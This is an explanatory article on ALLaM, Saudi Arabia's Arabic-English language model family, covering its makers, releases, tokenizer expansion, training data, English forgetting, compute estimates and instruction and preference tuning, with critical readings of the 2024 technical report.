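# ALLaM: Saudi Arabia's Arabic-English language models and their 2024 technical report

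## Who built ALLaM, and which models belong to the family

ALLaM, short for Arabic Large Language Model, is a family of AI models that read and write Arabic and English. The National Center for AI (NCAI) in Riyadh built it. NCAI is part of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body set up in 2019 to run national work on data and AI. SDAIA funded the project and announced the first model in 2023. In 2025 the family passed to HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company.

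Most of the technical detail about ALLaM comes from its makers, who published two versions of the same paper. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, July 2024), called the "2024 report" below, describes four models. The expanded version (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2025), written for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, adds a fifth model, a list of questions and answers, and examples of failures.

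### Basic terms, and the problem with English

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte, and each model comes with a tokenizer that splits text into tokens. How the tokenizer splits text matters a good deal for Arabic. *ALLaM*, the slides for a conference talk by Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, uses the common greeting *as-salamu alaykum* as an example. Llama-2, the American model from which most of the ALLaM family descends, splits it into 11 tokens, roughly one per letter, while ALLaM splits it into two.

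Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Larger models can generally learn more but cost more to train and run. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the network learns to predict each next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Developers then tune the base model on example instructions and on human judgements of its answers to produce an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots.

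A model's abilities depend heavily on its pretraining data, and the strongest models of 2024 were trained mainly on English. Bari and colleagues give this as their reason for building ALLaM. They argue that such models "often lack a connection to localized regional cultures and norms", and that this gap could lead to a slow and irreversible manipulation of regional identities and to cultural homogenization. They cite research for the missing connection but none for the effect on identities, so that part of the argument is best read as a worry rather than a finding. The slides are more openly political. One carries the phrase "Sovereign LLM: by the people, for the people" and lists large-scale manipulation campaigns among its authors' fears.

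Arabic's more than 400 million speakers create demand for language models, but a shortage of text makes those models hard to build. The NCAI team could draw on 4 trillion tokens of English of reasonable quality, but after its own crawling, scanning and transcribing it had only 270 billion tokens of natural Arabic, about one fifteenth as much. Machine translation from English supplied another 270 billion. Training also took a lot of computing power. Bari and colleagues had between 128 and 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips available and estimate the total training time at 5 million chip-hours. They note that several earlier Arabic models came from groups with limited resources. State funding let NCAI work at a larger scale.

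Jais and AceGPT came before ALLaM, and the 2024 report names them as the most prominent Arabic-focused models of the time. Jais's developers trained 13B and 30B models from scratch on Arabic, English and code. AceGPT started from Llama-2, as ALLaM did, but kept the original tokenizer.

### The models

The family has two branches. For the first, the team continued pretraining Llama-2, whose weights Meta had released in 2023, on a mixture of Arabic and English. The team trained the second from scratch, starting with random weights. The model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, uses "ALLaM" for models trained from scratch and "ALLaM-Adapted" for those built on someone else's weights, but the two papers use "ALLaM" for both.

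| Model | Starting point | Pretraining by NCAI | First described | Releases named by the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (adapted) | Llama-2 7B | 1.2 trillion tokens, Arabic and English | 2024 report | none |
| 13B | Llama-2 13B | 1.2 trillion tokens, Arabic and English | 2024 report | IBM watsonx |
| 70B | Llama-2 70B | 600 billion tokens, Arabic and English | 2024 report | none |
| 7B (from scratch) | random weights | 4 trillion tokens of English, then 1.2 trillion mixed | 2024 report | Microsoft Azure, Hugging Face |
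| 34B | random weights | English first, from a pool of 5.2 trillion tokens, then English, Arabic and instruction data | conference version | HUMAIN Chat |

The token counts for the three adapted models exclude the 2 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train Llama-2. Including them, the adapted 7B and 13B models were trained on 3.2 trillion tokens and the 70B on 2.6 trillion, compared with 5.2 trillion for the 7B trained from scratch. Because there are two 7B models with different training, a score for "ALLaM 7B" means little unless the reader knows which one was tested.

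The conference version is inconsistent about where the 34B model came from, almost certainly because of a slip in its list of contributions. There, Bari and colleagues count a 34B among the models that started from Llama-2, alongside the 7B, 13B and 70B, and then name a 7B and a 34B that started from random weights. Taken literally, that makes six models, two of them with 34 billion parameters. The rest of the paper supports only one 34B. In the training section, they describe a from-scratch run, and they list 7B, 13B and 70B when discussing the models with an expanded Llama-2 vocabulary. In the questions and answers, they explain that compute and a deadline allowed "only one training run of the 34B model". In their slides, they also list only the 7B, 13B and 70B under Llama-2 and put the 34B under training from scratch. Meta never released the general 34B version of Llama-2, so outsiders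 had no such weights to start from.

The conference version of the ALLaM paper uses "ALLaM-34B" in some places and "the 30B model" in others. Both names refer to the same model, since the team answered a question about the 34B's running time with a training log labelled "ALLaM-30B". The amount of English training before Arabic was added is less certain. The paper gives a pool of 5.2 trillion tokens, but the slides label the run "30B-4T", which suggests about 4 trillion.

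That log covers May to September 2024. The 34B model is absent from the 2024 report because it was still in training when the first version came out in July. The job ran for 67 days and stood idle for 61. Nearly 56 of the idle days were pauses to make room for other work on the same machines, and failures caused less than six days of downtime.

A "v0" series came before all of these models. In a note at the end of the 2024 report, Bari and colleagues explain that every model in the paper is a "v1" and that the team trained v0 on NeMo, a software framework from Nvidia. For v1 they adapted Megatron-LM, also from Nvidia, which splits the training of one large model across many chips. They do not give a reason for the change, but one engineer's list of tasks includes finding bugs in how NeMo saved and resumed runs, a serious weakness when training lasts weeks. Neither paper gives sizes or scores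 for v0, so the published results cannot be applied to whatever models SDAIA had in 2023.

### The team

Both versions of the paper list the same 25 authors and mark six of them as core contributors. Only the 2024 report has an appendix on who did what:

- M Saiful Bari, the corresponding author, led the research on what the team calls second-language acquisition, wrote the basic training framework and built the pipeline for tuning the models afterwards.
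- Yazeed Alnumay ran the machine translation of training text, worked on fitting new Arabic tokens into the model, and built the automatic tests.
- Haidar Khan guided and reviewed all parts of the work, with most attention to pretraining and tuning, and wrote much of the paper.
- Areeb Alowisheq managed the training team.
- Nora Al-Twairesh managed data and evaluation.
- Abdalghani Abujabal led a major part of the data work, including the examples for tuning, and standardized the human checking of that data.

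The appendix credits Bari with training "all the models explained in the paper" and Khan with training the 7B model from scratch, so they presumably shared that run. Zaki Alawami led the computing infrastructure, Ahmed Abdelali led the scanning of Arabic books, and Norah Alzahrani ran the comparisons in which people judged the models' answers. Eight of the 25 authors, including Abujabal, worked on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out where it misbehaves.

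The conference version replaces this appendix with a long acknowledgment. In it, Bari and colleagues thank Mishari Almishari and Yaser Alonaizan for leading the ALLaM project, and name dozens of colleagues in data acquisition, infrastructure and project management. They also name 28 human evaluators. The model card on Hugging Face has nearly the same list and describes the people on it as "in-house professionals". The organisation that built ALLaM therefore seems to have supplied the evaluators too, which is common in the industry but is a reason to treat the human comparisons with some caution.

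### Releases, and how open they are

The 13B model reached outside users first, in May 2024, when SDAIA put it on watsonx, IBM's platform for business AI. The 7B model trained from scratch followed on Microsoft's Azure cloud in September 2024. Both platforms are commercial, and a provider can offer a model there without publishing its weights. Customers can then send the model questions and receive answers, but nobody outside the provider can inspect the weights, retrain them or run the model on their own machines.

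Downloadable weights came later, with a preview of the 7B model trained from scratch. HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* page on Hugging Face offers them in two revisions. The page gives no release date, but the 2025 conference version of the paper already points readers to an ALLaM account on the site, and the slides link to a 7B instruct model there.

This preview differs slightly from the model that the papers measured. Its card lists 7 million instructions and 260,000 preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better), while the 2024 report lists about 6 million and 245,000. A researcher who downloads the preview therefore probably won't reproduce the published scores exactly. The card also gives a context limit of 4,096 tokens, which is how much text the model can consider at once, and includes a warning that developers should run their own safety evaluations before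 using the model in a product.

In the ethical statement of the 2024 report, Bari and colleagues write that ALLaM models "are made openly available to foster collaboration and further research". This overstated their availability in July 2024. Of the releases that Bari and colleagues later cited, only the 13B model on IBM's watsonx platform was out by then. The conference version keeps the sentence but gives a more careful account in its questions and answers. Asked there whether they will open the models, Bari and colleagues name the watsonx and Azure releases and promise to open more as they build better tools for assessing risk.

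The public can currently download only the 7B instruct model that was trained from scratch. The makers have announced no comparable release of the 13B, 34B or 70B models, although the 70B has the best results in most of the Arabic tests in the 2024 report. The training text is also closed, and in a footnote to the report the team mentions an audit of its pretraining data and says it has no timeline for "when or if" it can share any. For the other models, outsiders depend on the makers' figures or on access through a product.

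### From SDAIA to HUMAIN

HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, took over ALLaM in 2025. The download instructions on the Hugging Face page now use HUMAIN's account, though the sample code further down still uses the older ALLaM one. HUMAIN continues to credit the model to NCAI at SDAIA. In August 2025 the company launched HUMAIN Chat, a public chatbot that runs on the 34B model, the largest NCAI had trained from scratch. The model's weights stayed private.

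In September 2026 HUMAIN presented its next Arabic model, humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). The model builds on MiniMax's open-source M3 line. Jais and ALLaM both came years earlier, so Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) is wrong to call humain-m3 the first large language model in the world designed specifically for Arabic.

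The adapted ALLaM models build on American weights and humain-m3 builds on Chinese ones, so both projects began with a foreign model and aimed to improve its Arabic. NCAI's own staff gathered the data for ALLaM, trained the models and learned from their mistakes, and later trained the 7B and 34B models without foreign weights. MiniMax, by contrast, delivered humain-m3 to order. Buying a model is a step away from sovereignty if "sovereign" means being able to make one at home, but it may be a sensible choice if the aim is good Arabic at a reasonable price, since the open models of 2026 are far stronger than Llama-2 was.

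Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treats the purchase as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major partnerships with American technology companies. HUMAIN had reached an agreement with Microsoft a month earlier, in August 2026.

Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reported new products in November, but it is unclear whether any of them will run on ALLaM or whether humain-m3 will replace it. The 7B preview still has users, with about 11,000 downloads in a month shown on its Hugging Face page.

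## How an English model was taught Arabic

Meta trained Llama-2 mostly on English, so its tokenizer broke Arabic words into fragments and the network had learned little Arabic. NCAI dealt with the tokenizer first, then resumed pretraining on a mixture of Arabic and English.

### Expanding the vocabulary

Llama-2's tokenizer has a fixed list of 32,000 tokens. Only 46 of them contain an Arabic letter, and most of those are single characters. Some Arabic letters aren't on the list, so the tokenizer splits them into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Arabic therefore has a high average number of tokens per word, a measure called fertility.

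Bari and colleagues name three problems with high fertility. Training is less efficient because the same text takes up more tokens. Answers take longer because the model produces one token at a time. The model can also process less text at once because its context is limited to a fixed number of tokens. Their slides list two token counts for 230 billion words of text: 308 billion and 1.2 trillion. These appear to be the counts for ALLaM and Llama-2 respectively, which would mean about 1.3 and 5.2 tokens per word. At those rates, a context of 4,096 tokens would hold about 3,000 words with ALLaM's tokenizer and fewer than 800 with Llama-2's.

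To lower fertility, the team trained a separate tokenizer on Arabic text and merged it into Llama-2's, adding every token the original lacked. The merged tokenizer splits Arabic about as efficiently as the Arabic-only one. The conference version gives the new vocabulary as 61,568 tokens in the main text but 61,586 in the appendix.

The smaller number is probably right. The appendix lists 29,552 Arabic tokens after the merge, 46 of which were already in the original vocabulary of 32,000. Adding the other 29,506 makes 61,506. The Megatron-LM training framework rounds a vocabulary up to a multiple of 128 by default, which would turn 61,506 into 61,568.

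### Starting values for the new tokens

The network stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The new Arabic tokens had no embeddings, so the team compared two ways of creating them. One was to start from random numbers. The other was to split each new token into pieces with the old tokenizer and average the embeddings of those pieces. If the old tokenizer splits a token into k pieces, t₁ to tₖ, the starting embedding is:

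e_new = (1/k) Σ e_old(tᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

For example, Llama-2's token list lacks the letter ؤ (U+0624 in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters). The old tokenizer splits it into two bytes, 0xD8 and 0xA4, so k = 2 and the starting embedding is ½ [e_old(0xD8) + e_old(0xA4)]. The method works for every possible token because the old tokenizer can split any character it lacks into bytes.

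The average is a crude starting point because it ignores order. Two words made of the same pieces begin with identical embeddings, and training has to make them different. In a trial of up to 80 billion tokens, Bari and colleagues still found that averaging sped up learning "dramatically" compared with starting from random numbers. They measured this on Arabic and English versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and plotted both curves but did not quantify the difference. *AraToken* (2025), a paper on adapting the Chinese model Qwen3 to Arabic, describes a more elaborate method called FOCUS, which builds each new embedding from tokens with similar meanings.

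The team did not report a trial that kept Llama-2's original vocabulary. Its experiments therefore show how to initialize the new tokens well, but not how much the larger vocabulary improved the model's Arabic. AceGPT kept the original tokenizer but was trained on different data, so comparing it with ALLaM does not isolate the effect of the vocabulary.

### The training text

To its 540 billion tokens of Arabic, half of them natural and half machine-translated, the team added 660 billion of English. The natural Arabic came from web pages, news, books, more than a million Wikipedia articles and transcripts of audio books and news. The team filtered the web pages in four steps:

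- It dropped pages that a language detector scored below 95% for Arabic.
- It dropped pages with fewer than 30 words.
- It dropped pages with duplicate addresses or a high proportion of spam and stop words (very common words such as "and").
- It dropped exact copies of other pages.

The team also tried removing near-copies, but this discarded too much of an already scarce supply. Some repetition therefore probably remains.

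Arabic speakers mostly write in Modern Standard Arabic and talk in regional dialects, which differ considerably from it and from one another. Bari and colleagues did not set out to collect any dialect. Web text contains some, but they do not know how much, because software still struggles to identify it.

The team produced the translated half by running English Wikipedia articles, books, web pages and scientific papers through its own translation system. It also kept the English originals in the mixture, hoping that having both would help the model connect the two languages, which Bari and colleagues call language alignment. The system scored about 25 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Translations that score in that range are usually readable but have frequent errors.

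SDAIA's publicity puts the Arabic data at 500 billion tokens. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia's Allam LLM now available on Microsoft Azure* (2024), 16 public entities helped to assemble the data, which included the text of 300 books and formed the largest Arabic training dataset in the world. SDAIA's *ALLaM 1 13b instruct model card*, which describes an earlier release, also gives 500 billion. That is close to the 540 billion total in the papers and nearly twice the amount of natural Arabic, so the figure almost certainly includes translations, which the news article does not mention.

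The table shows what each part of the mixture contained.

| Type of text | English | Natural Arabic | Translated Arabic | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 31% | 71% | 65% | 48% |
| Books | 9% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Wikipedia | none | 0.7% | 0.61% | 0.3% |
| News | none | 14% | none | 3% |
| Science | 16% | none | 22% | 14% |
| Code | 39% | none | none | 21% |
| Mathematics | 5% | none | none | 2.5% |
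| Other | none | 1.3% | 0.39% | 0.2% |

English supplied 55% of the mixture, and each of the two kinds of Arabic supplied 22.5%. Web pages made up 31% of the English, 71% of one kind of Arabic and 65% of the other, or about 48% of the whole mixture. The team limited the English web pages because Llama-2 had already trained on so many of them. All of the Arabic text labelled as science was translated.

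### Testing the recipe

The team tested several of its choices in shorter runs. To set the balance of languages, it trained with six ratios of Arabic to English for up to 20 billion tokens and picked 45% Arabic and 55% English, based on MMLU scores in English and in Arabic translation. One sentence in the 2024 report misprints this ratio as "45/45". These runs covered less than 2% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in the full training of the 7B and 13B models. The accuracy scale on the results chart runs from 25% to 40%, and guessing on a four-option test gives 25%. Bari and colleagues warn that some tests show no improvement until 1.5 trillion tokens, which makes them poor guides to early decisions. The chosen ratio is sensible, but the trial does not establish that it was the best one for the full run.

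The best share of older material also depends on the starting model. *Jais 3* (2026) describes adapting K2 Horizon, a model family that already handled Arabic fairly well. The Jais team tried keeping 10%, 25% or 50% of the base model's earlier training data in the mixture and chose 25%. NCAI had to assemble its own English text because Meta has not released Llama-2's training data.

A longer trial, up to 500 billion tokens, compared training with and without translated Arabic. The run with translations had a higher loss, meaning it predicted its training text less accurately, but the two runs trained on different text, so their losses are weak evidence of which model was better. The run with translations had fewer spikes in its gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of text pushes on the weights. Such spikes are a sign of unstable training. The run with translations also forgot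 less English. Bari and colleagues credit the translations for this, but they do not say what text replaced them in the other run. The benefit could have come from matching documents in two languages or from a wider range of topics in Arabic.

The team also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one part. In runs of up to 4 billion tokens, 10% dropout helped Arabic slightly but hurt English, and the team left it out.

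The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, caused more trouble. Meta had lowered Llama-2's rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of training, and NCAI continued at that value. When the team raised the rate and then lowered it again, English performance usually dropped sharply. The same problem arose with the 7B model trained from scratch. According to their slides, Bari and colleagues tried rates between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for 10 billion tokens each, then settled on a constant 3 × 10⁻⁵. The Jais team used the same constant rate for the main stage of its own 7B model in 2026.

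### Training from scratch

For the models that did not start from Llama-2 weights, the team could have mixed Arabic and English from the start of training. When it tried this with models of 1 billion parameters, English sometimes suffered, or the models learned both languages slowly. Bari and colleagues suspect that a language with less text gets diluted among trillions of tokens of a language with more, even when developers repeat the smaller language's text to raise its share. They did not test this explanation at full size.

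The ALLaM team trained the 7B model on English alone before moving to a mixture of Arabic and English. The model's tokenizer covered both languages from the start, so its vocabulary did not need to be expanded. The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fell gradually to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The team trained the 34B model differently, keeping the learning rate constant during the English stage and lowering it only in the second stage, when it introduced Arabic. This avoided having to raise the rate again later. The team could also return to the checkpoint saved before the decrease, continue training in English, and repeat the shorter Arabic stage for another release. In their slides, Bari and colleagues say they don't know how this affects scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power.

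The second stage also used different data. Instruction data made up 12% of it, whereas the adapted models had none during pretraining, and the share of translated Arabic fell from 22.5% to 16%. For English, the team filtered RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web pages, and discarded 85.9% of the documents. Most of those discarded were exact duplicates or were rejected by a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books or other selected web text. The team made all these changes in a single training run, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

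### Did the models forget English?

Neural networks can lose earlier abilities when they are trained on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The abstracts of both versions of the paper say that a model can be taught Arabic "without any catastrophic forgetting" of English. In the summary on the conference website, Bari and colleagues more cautiously write "without any major catastrophic forgetting".

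Their training curves for HellaSwag, an English test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, support the more careful wording. Scores for the smaller models fell when Arabic was added to the training data, while the 70B model improved in both languages. Bari and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity. That is plausible, but the 70B also trained on only half as much of the Arabic-English mixture, so it had less opportunity to forget English.

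The smaller models seem to have recovered by the end. The table compares Llama-2 with the finished ALLaM base models. TriviaQA and NQ Open consist of factual questions without answer choices.

| Size | Model | HellaSwag | English MMLU | TriviaQA | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Llama-2 | 75.97 | 41.23 | 52.51 | 14.99 |
| 7B | ALLaM (adapted) | 76.17 | 40.71 | 42.10 | 13.96 |
| 13B | Llama-2 | 79.39 | 50.50 | 60.89 | 14.93 |
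| 13B | ALLaM | 80.13 | 49.64 | 35.73 | 19.36 |
| 70B | Llama-2 | 83.81 | 65.22 | 72.21 | 25.43 |
| 70B | ALLaM | 85.22 | 66.22 | 51.91 | 26.15 |

HellaSwag scores ended slightly higher at every model size, and MMLU scores moved by about a point or less. But TriviaQA scores fell by 10 points for the 7B model, 25 for the 13B and 20 for the 70B. Bari and colleagues do not explain the drop. The models may have lost some factual knowledge, but their NQ Open scores did not fall as sharply, so a change in how they phrased their answers could also be responsible. The models kept most of their English ability, but a 25-point fall on one test is hard to reconcile with the claim that they learned Arabic "without any catastrophic forgetting" of English.

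### Computing power

A common rule of thumb gives a rough check on the 5 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) that Bari and colleagues report. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × parameters × tokens. For the four models in the 2024 report, that gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (adapted) | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.50 × 10²³ |
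| 13B | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.94 × 10²³ |
| 70B | 70 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2.52 × 10²³ |
| 7B (from scratch) | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.18 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | 6.1 × 10²³ |

The team measured speeds of 135 to 167 trillion operations per second on each chip. At 150 trillion, the four runs would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the reported figure. Trials, failed runs, the earlier v0 models and machine translation could have contributed to the rest, but the team gives no breakdown.

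The conference version adds the 34B model but repeats the 5 million figure. The 67 days of active training in that model's log come to about 1.6 million GPU-hours if the team used all 1,024 of its chips. At 150 trillion operations per second per chip, this would be enough for roughly 4.4 trillion tokens. If the log covers the whole run, the model cannot have trained on all 5.2 trillion tokens in its English pool, and the slides' figure of about 4 trillion is more believable.

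### Later work on Arabic adaptation

Vocabulary expansion matters less now than it did for Llama-2, because newer general models handle Arabic script better. Llama-3 needs four tokens for the greeting that Llama-2 splits into 11. K2 Horizon's tokenizer, trained on text that was about a quarter Arabic, needs 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, so the Jais team left the vocabulary unchanged. The team's further training still raised average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points, so an efficient tokenizer does not remove the need for Arabic data.

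Expanding the vocabulary also has drawbacks, especially for small models. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) describes a model with 518 million parameters and an expanded vocabulary of 178,697 tokens. During training, the model calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Storing those scores for a single batch would take 44 GiB of memory, so the developers had to use a method that avoids storing them all. ACRPS's *The DALLA Suite* describes a way to keep the vocabulary the same size by replacing tokens for languages the finished model will not need with Arabic ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion*, add Arabic tokens gradually instead of all at once.

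Translated text, by contrast, has remained common. A survey in the *Arab World Regional Special Section* of the magazine *Communications of the ACM* attributes this to the scarcity of digital Arabic. In Jais 3, translated and synthetic sources, including some English originals, made up 44% of the main training stage, while natural Arabic web text and literature made up 19%. The team found that its translation system often truncated long mathematical derivations, and the team more than halved the share of mathematics it planned to translate.

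Experiments with smaller models support training on translated text, up to a point. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) tested models of 124 million to 774 million parameters that were pretrained on machine-translated text. The larger models were better at predicting text by native writers, so they had not just learned the quirks of translation. After some further training on native text, they often beat models trained on native text alone, but they did worse on tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic language. This is a problem for ALLaM's makers, who wanted a model that reflected Arab culture but translated half of their Arabic training text from English.

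The quality of natural text matters too. *AQL-Lite* (2026) compared training a multilingual model on 1 billion tokens of raw Arabic web text with training it on the same amount of carefully filtered text. The raw text brought no improvement over the original model, while the model trained on filtered text scored 3.51 points higher on average across four Arabic tests. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which covers another family of Arabic models, also concluded that quality matters more than quantity when the starting model has already trained on a lot of Arabic. Llama-2 had not trained on much Arabic, so NCAI probably gained more from the volume of text than a team starting from a 2026 model would.

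## How the models were tuned to human preferences and Arabic culture

NCAI turned the ALLaM base models into instruct models through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The team also used these steps to make the answers suit Arabic-speaking users.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Bari and colleagues use "alignment" in two senses. Language alignment links English and Arabic during pretraining, so that knowledge learned from English text can also help the model answer questions in Arabic. Preference alignment comes afterwards and trains the model to give answers that people judge to be good. Even excellent language alignment does not by itself prevent a model from giving harmful answers in Arabic, such as instructions for making a weapon.

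In the conference version, Bari and colleagues explain that the phrase "language alignment at scale" refers only to pretraining, though readers can easily take it for a claim about human preferences.

Bari and colleagues describe the models as having "the goal of supporting the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world", as a remedy for the "cultural homogenization" they fear from English-centred AI. Pretraining on Arabic text gives a model knowledge of those values, but the text contains many conflicting views. Tuning has more influence on which of these views the model gives.

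### Supervised fine-tuning

The team called its collection of example prompts and answers Ultra-Instinct. The first version had 12 million examples, half in English and half in Arabic. The English examples came mainly from public web pages. For Arabic, the team used public and proprietary sources, with help from subject experts and local institutes that specialize in Arabic language, history and politics. The team also generated examples with other language models and machine-translated English ones. As with the translated pretraining text, the translation may have brought in the assumptions of English-speaking writers. Bari and colleagues call the result "human driven" rather than human generated.

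For the second version, the team cut the collection in half. It removed exact and near duplicates, discarded poor machine translations, and checked the examples for length and variety. People also reviewed random samples. The average prompt shrank from 147 words to 61, while the average answer grew from 97 words to 136. Short answers remained more common in Arabic than in English.

The team trained one 13B model on each version to compare them. ETEC is a set of questions from Saudi education exams, and ACVA is a test of Arab cultural values.

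| Test | First version (12 million) | Second version (6 million) |
|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| MMLU translated into Arabic | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| English MMLU | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Arabic school exams | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| ETEC | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| ACVA | 79.8 | 76.7 |

Bari and colleagues conclude that both versions performed equally well and that filtering saved time and money without reducing quality. That holds for five of the six tests, where the scores differ by less than a point. On ACVA, the model trained on the filtered data scored 3.1 points lower, a drop they do not discuss. With only one model per version, it is unclear whether filtering or chance caused the drop, but it was worth investigating given the project's cultural aim.

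During fine-tuning, the model reads a prompt x and learns to predict the example answer y, one token at a time. Training lowers the loss, which here is:

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer

The team masked the prompt, so errors in predicting its tokens did not count towards the loss. The model therefore learned to answer questions rather than write them.

Many of the examples are conversations, which the team split into one sample per turn. A conversation with three questions and three replies becomes three samples: the first exchange alone, the first two exchanges, and all three. Presumably only the last reply in each sample counts towards the loss, since otherwise the first reply would count three times and the last only once. The drawback is that the samples repeat earlier exchanges, so a ten-turn conversation with exchanges of equal length grows to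 55 exchanges' worth of text. Developers can avoid the repetition by keeping the conversation whole and masking only the user's turns.

Long conversations also exposed a fault in Llama-2's tokenizer, which split the markers for the beginning and end of a sequence into several tokens. The team patched the software, then trained on the second version of Ultra-Instinct three times, in batches of 1,024 samples. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, one sixth of the rate the team had used to continue pretraining Llama-2.

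Over many rounds of training, Bari and colleagues found that quality dropped noticeably when even 1% of the examples had faults such as empty answers or broken formatting. In a collection of 6 million, that would be 60,000 examples. They give no scores showing the size of the drop.

### The preference data

The fine-tuned models gave terse answers and had "limited guardrails", so the team used preference training to fix both problems. Some of the training prompts came from people who had tested early versions. The team picked others by hand to cover ethical dilemmas, Middle Eastern culture, religions, illegal activities, human rights, awareness of the user's locale, and the model's personality.

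Some prompts represented "attack vectors", or ways to make a model misbehave. Bari and colleagues give no fuller description of their red-teaming, and they do not report which attacks they tried, how many succeeded, or whether the finished models resisted them.

The team used the testers' feedback to identify preferred answers. If the testers approved none, a model wrote a new answer and a person checked it. Bari and colleagues contrast this method with that used for Zephyr, an open model from 2023 whose developers relied on AI judgements at scale. The ALLaM team chose to collect less data and have people review, edit and verify it.

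The rejected answers came either from the model in training or from a similar one. The team assumed, without checking, that its preferred answers were good enough to beat them almost every time.

This work produced 25,854 triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. To enlarge the set, the team had the model generate ten more answers to each prompt and used them as rejected answers. The team varied the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and the nucleus sampling setting, which restricts the choice to the most likely ones. Ten answers per prompt would add 258,540 triplets, but after filtering the set contained about 245,000.

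The figure of 245,000 triplets overstates the human contribution, because the triplets contain at most 25,854 different preferred answers, each paired with nine or ten rejected ones on average. The method works better for questions with one right answer than for contested ones. If the model generated a different but equally defensible answer to a question about human rights, that answer still served as the rejected one.

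### Direct preference optimization

The team trained on these triplets with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its standard form, the loss for one triplet is:

L = −ln σ( β [ ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer with probability π, and a copy frozen before preference training gives it with probability π_ref. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its frozen copy, with smaller values letting it differ more.

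At first the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Suppose training then makes the preferred answer about 4.5 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about 0.6 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 1.5 and −0.5, a difference of 2. Multiplying by β gives 0.2, so the loss is −ln σ(0.2) ≈ 0.598. The loss has fallen only slightly, so training continues to widen the difference. At a difference of 20, the loss would be about 0.127.

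The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Values of −1 and −3 also give a loss of 0.598, even though the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. The loss can therefore fall without the model giving good answers more often, so developers have to test its answers directly.

The team went through the preference data once, in batches of 512, for about 480 updates. The learning rate fell from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. In early trials with small datasets, the models got worse when only 0.1% of the data was bad, for example because of mislabelled pairs or poor answers that had been approved. Some of those models repeated the same text or became incoherent. Bari and colleagues do not know whether a larger dataset makes such errors harmless. These results raise doubts about the decision not to check the rejected answers, because a preferred answer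 that is "almost always better" could still be worse in more than one in a thousand pairs.

The main alternative was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. With PPO, the model generates new answers throughout training and a separate reward model scores them, which takes more computing power and engineering. DPO needs no reward model and can use answers collected in advance. Bari and colleagues say they chose DPO because of "logistical constraints" related to their computers and schedule, and did not compare the results of the two methods. They planned to try PPO later.

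### How precisely the makers define the cultural aim

The prompt topics include Middle Eastern culture, religion and human rights, but Bari and colleagues do not publish the standards for a good answer to such prompts. Neither version of the paper includes guidelines for the people who reviewed the preference data. Bari and colleagues also do not state how many reviewers there were, which countries they came from, or who decided when they disagreed. The conference version adds one example of "Arabic cultural alignment", which compares an ALLaM answer with one from GPT-4, but a single example is not enough to define a standard.

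Bari and colleagues do publish instructions for a different group, the evaluators who compared finished models. They had to favour coherent, grammatical and reasonable answers in the right language, without toxicity, hate speech or bias. Three people judged each pair of answers, and a fourth broke ties. The instructions do not define bias or mention culture or religion. The test questions covered seven subjects, including politics and ethics, but the published win rates combine all seven.

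Written standards were an option for tuning the models. Bari and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model judges answers against a list of principles. People can read and argue about such principles, even if they dislike them.

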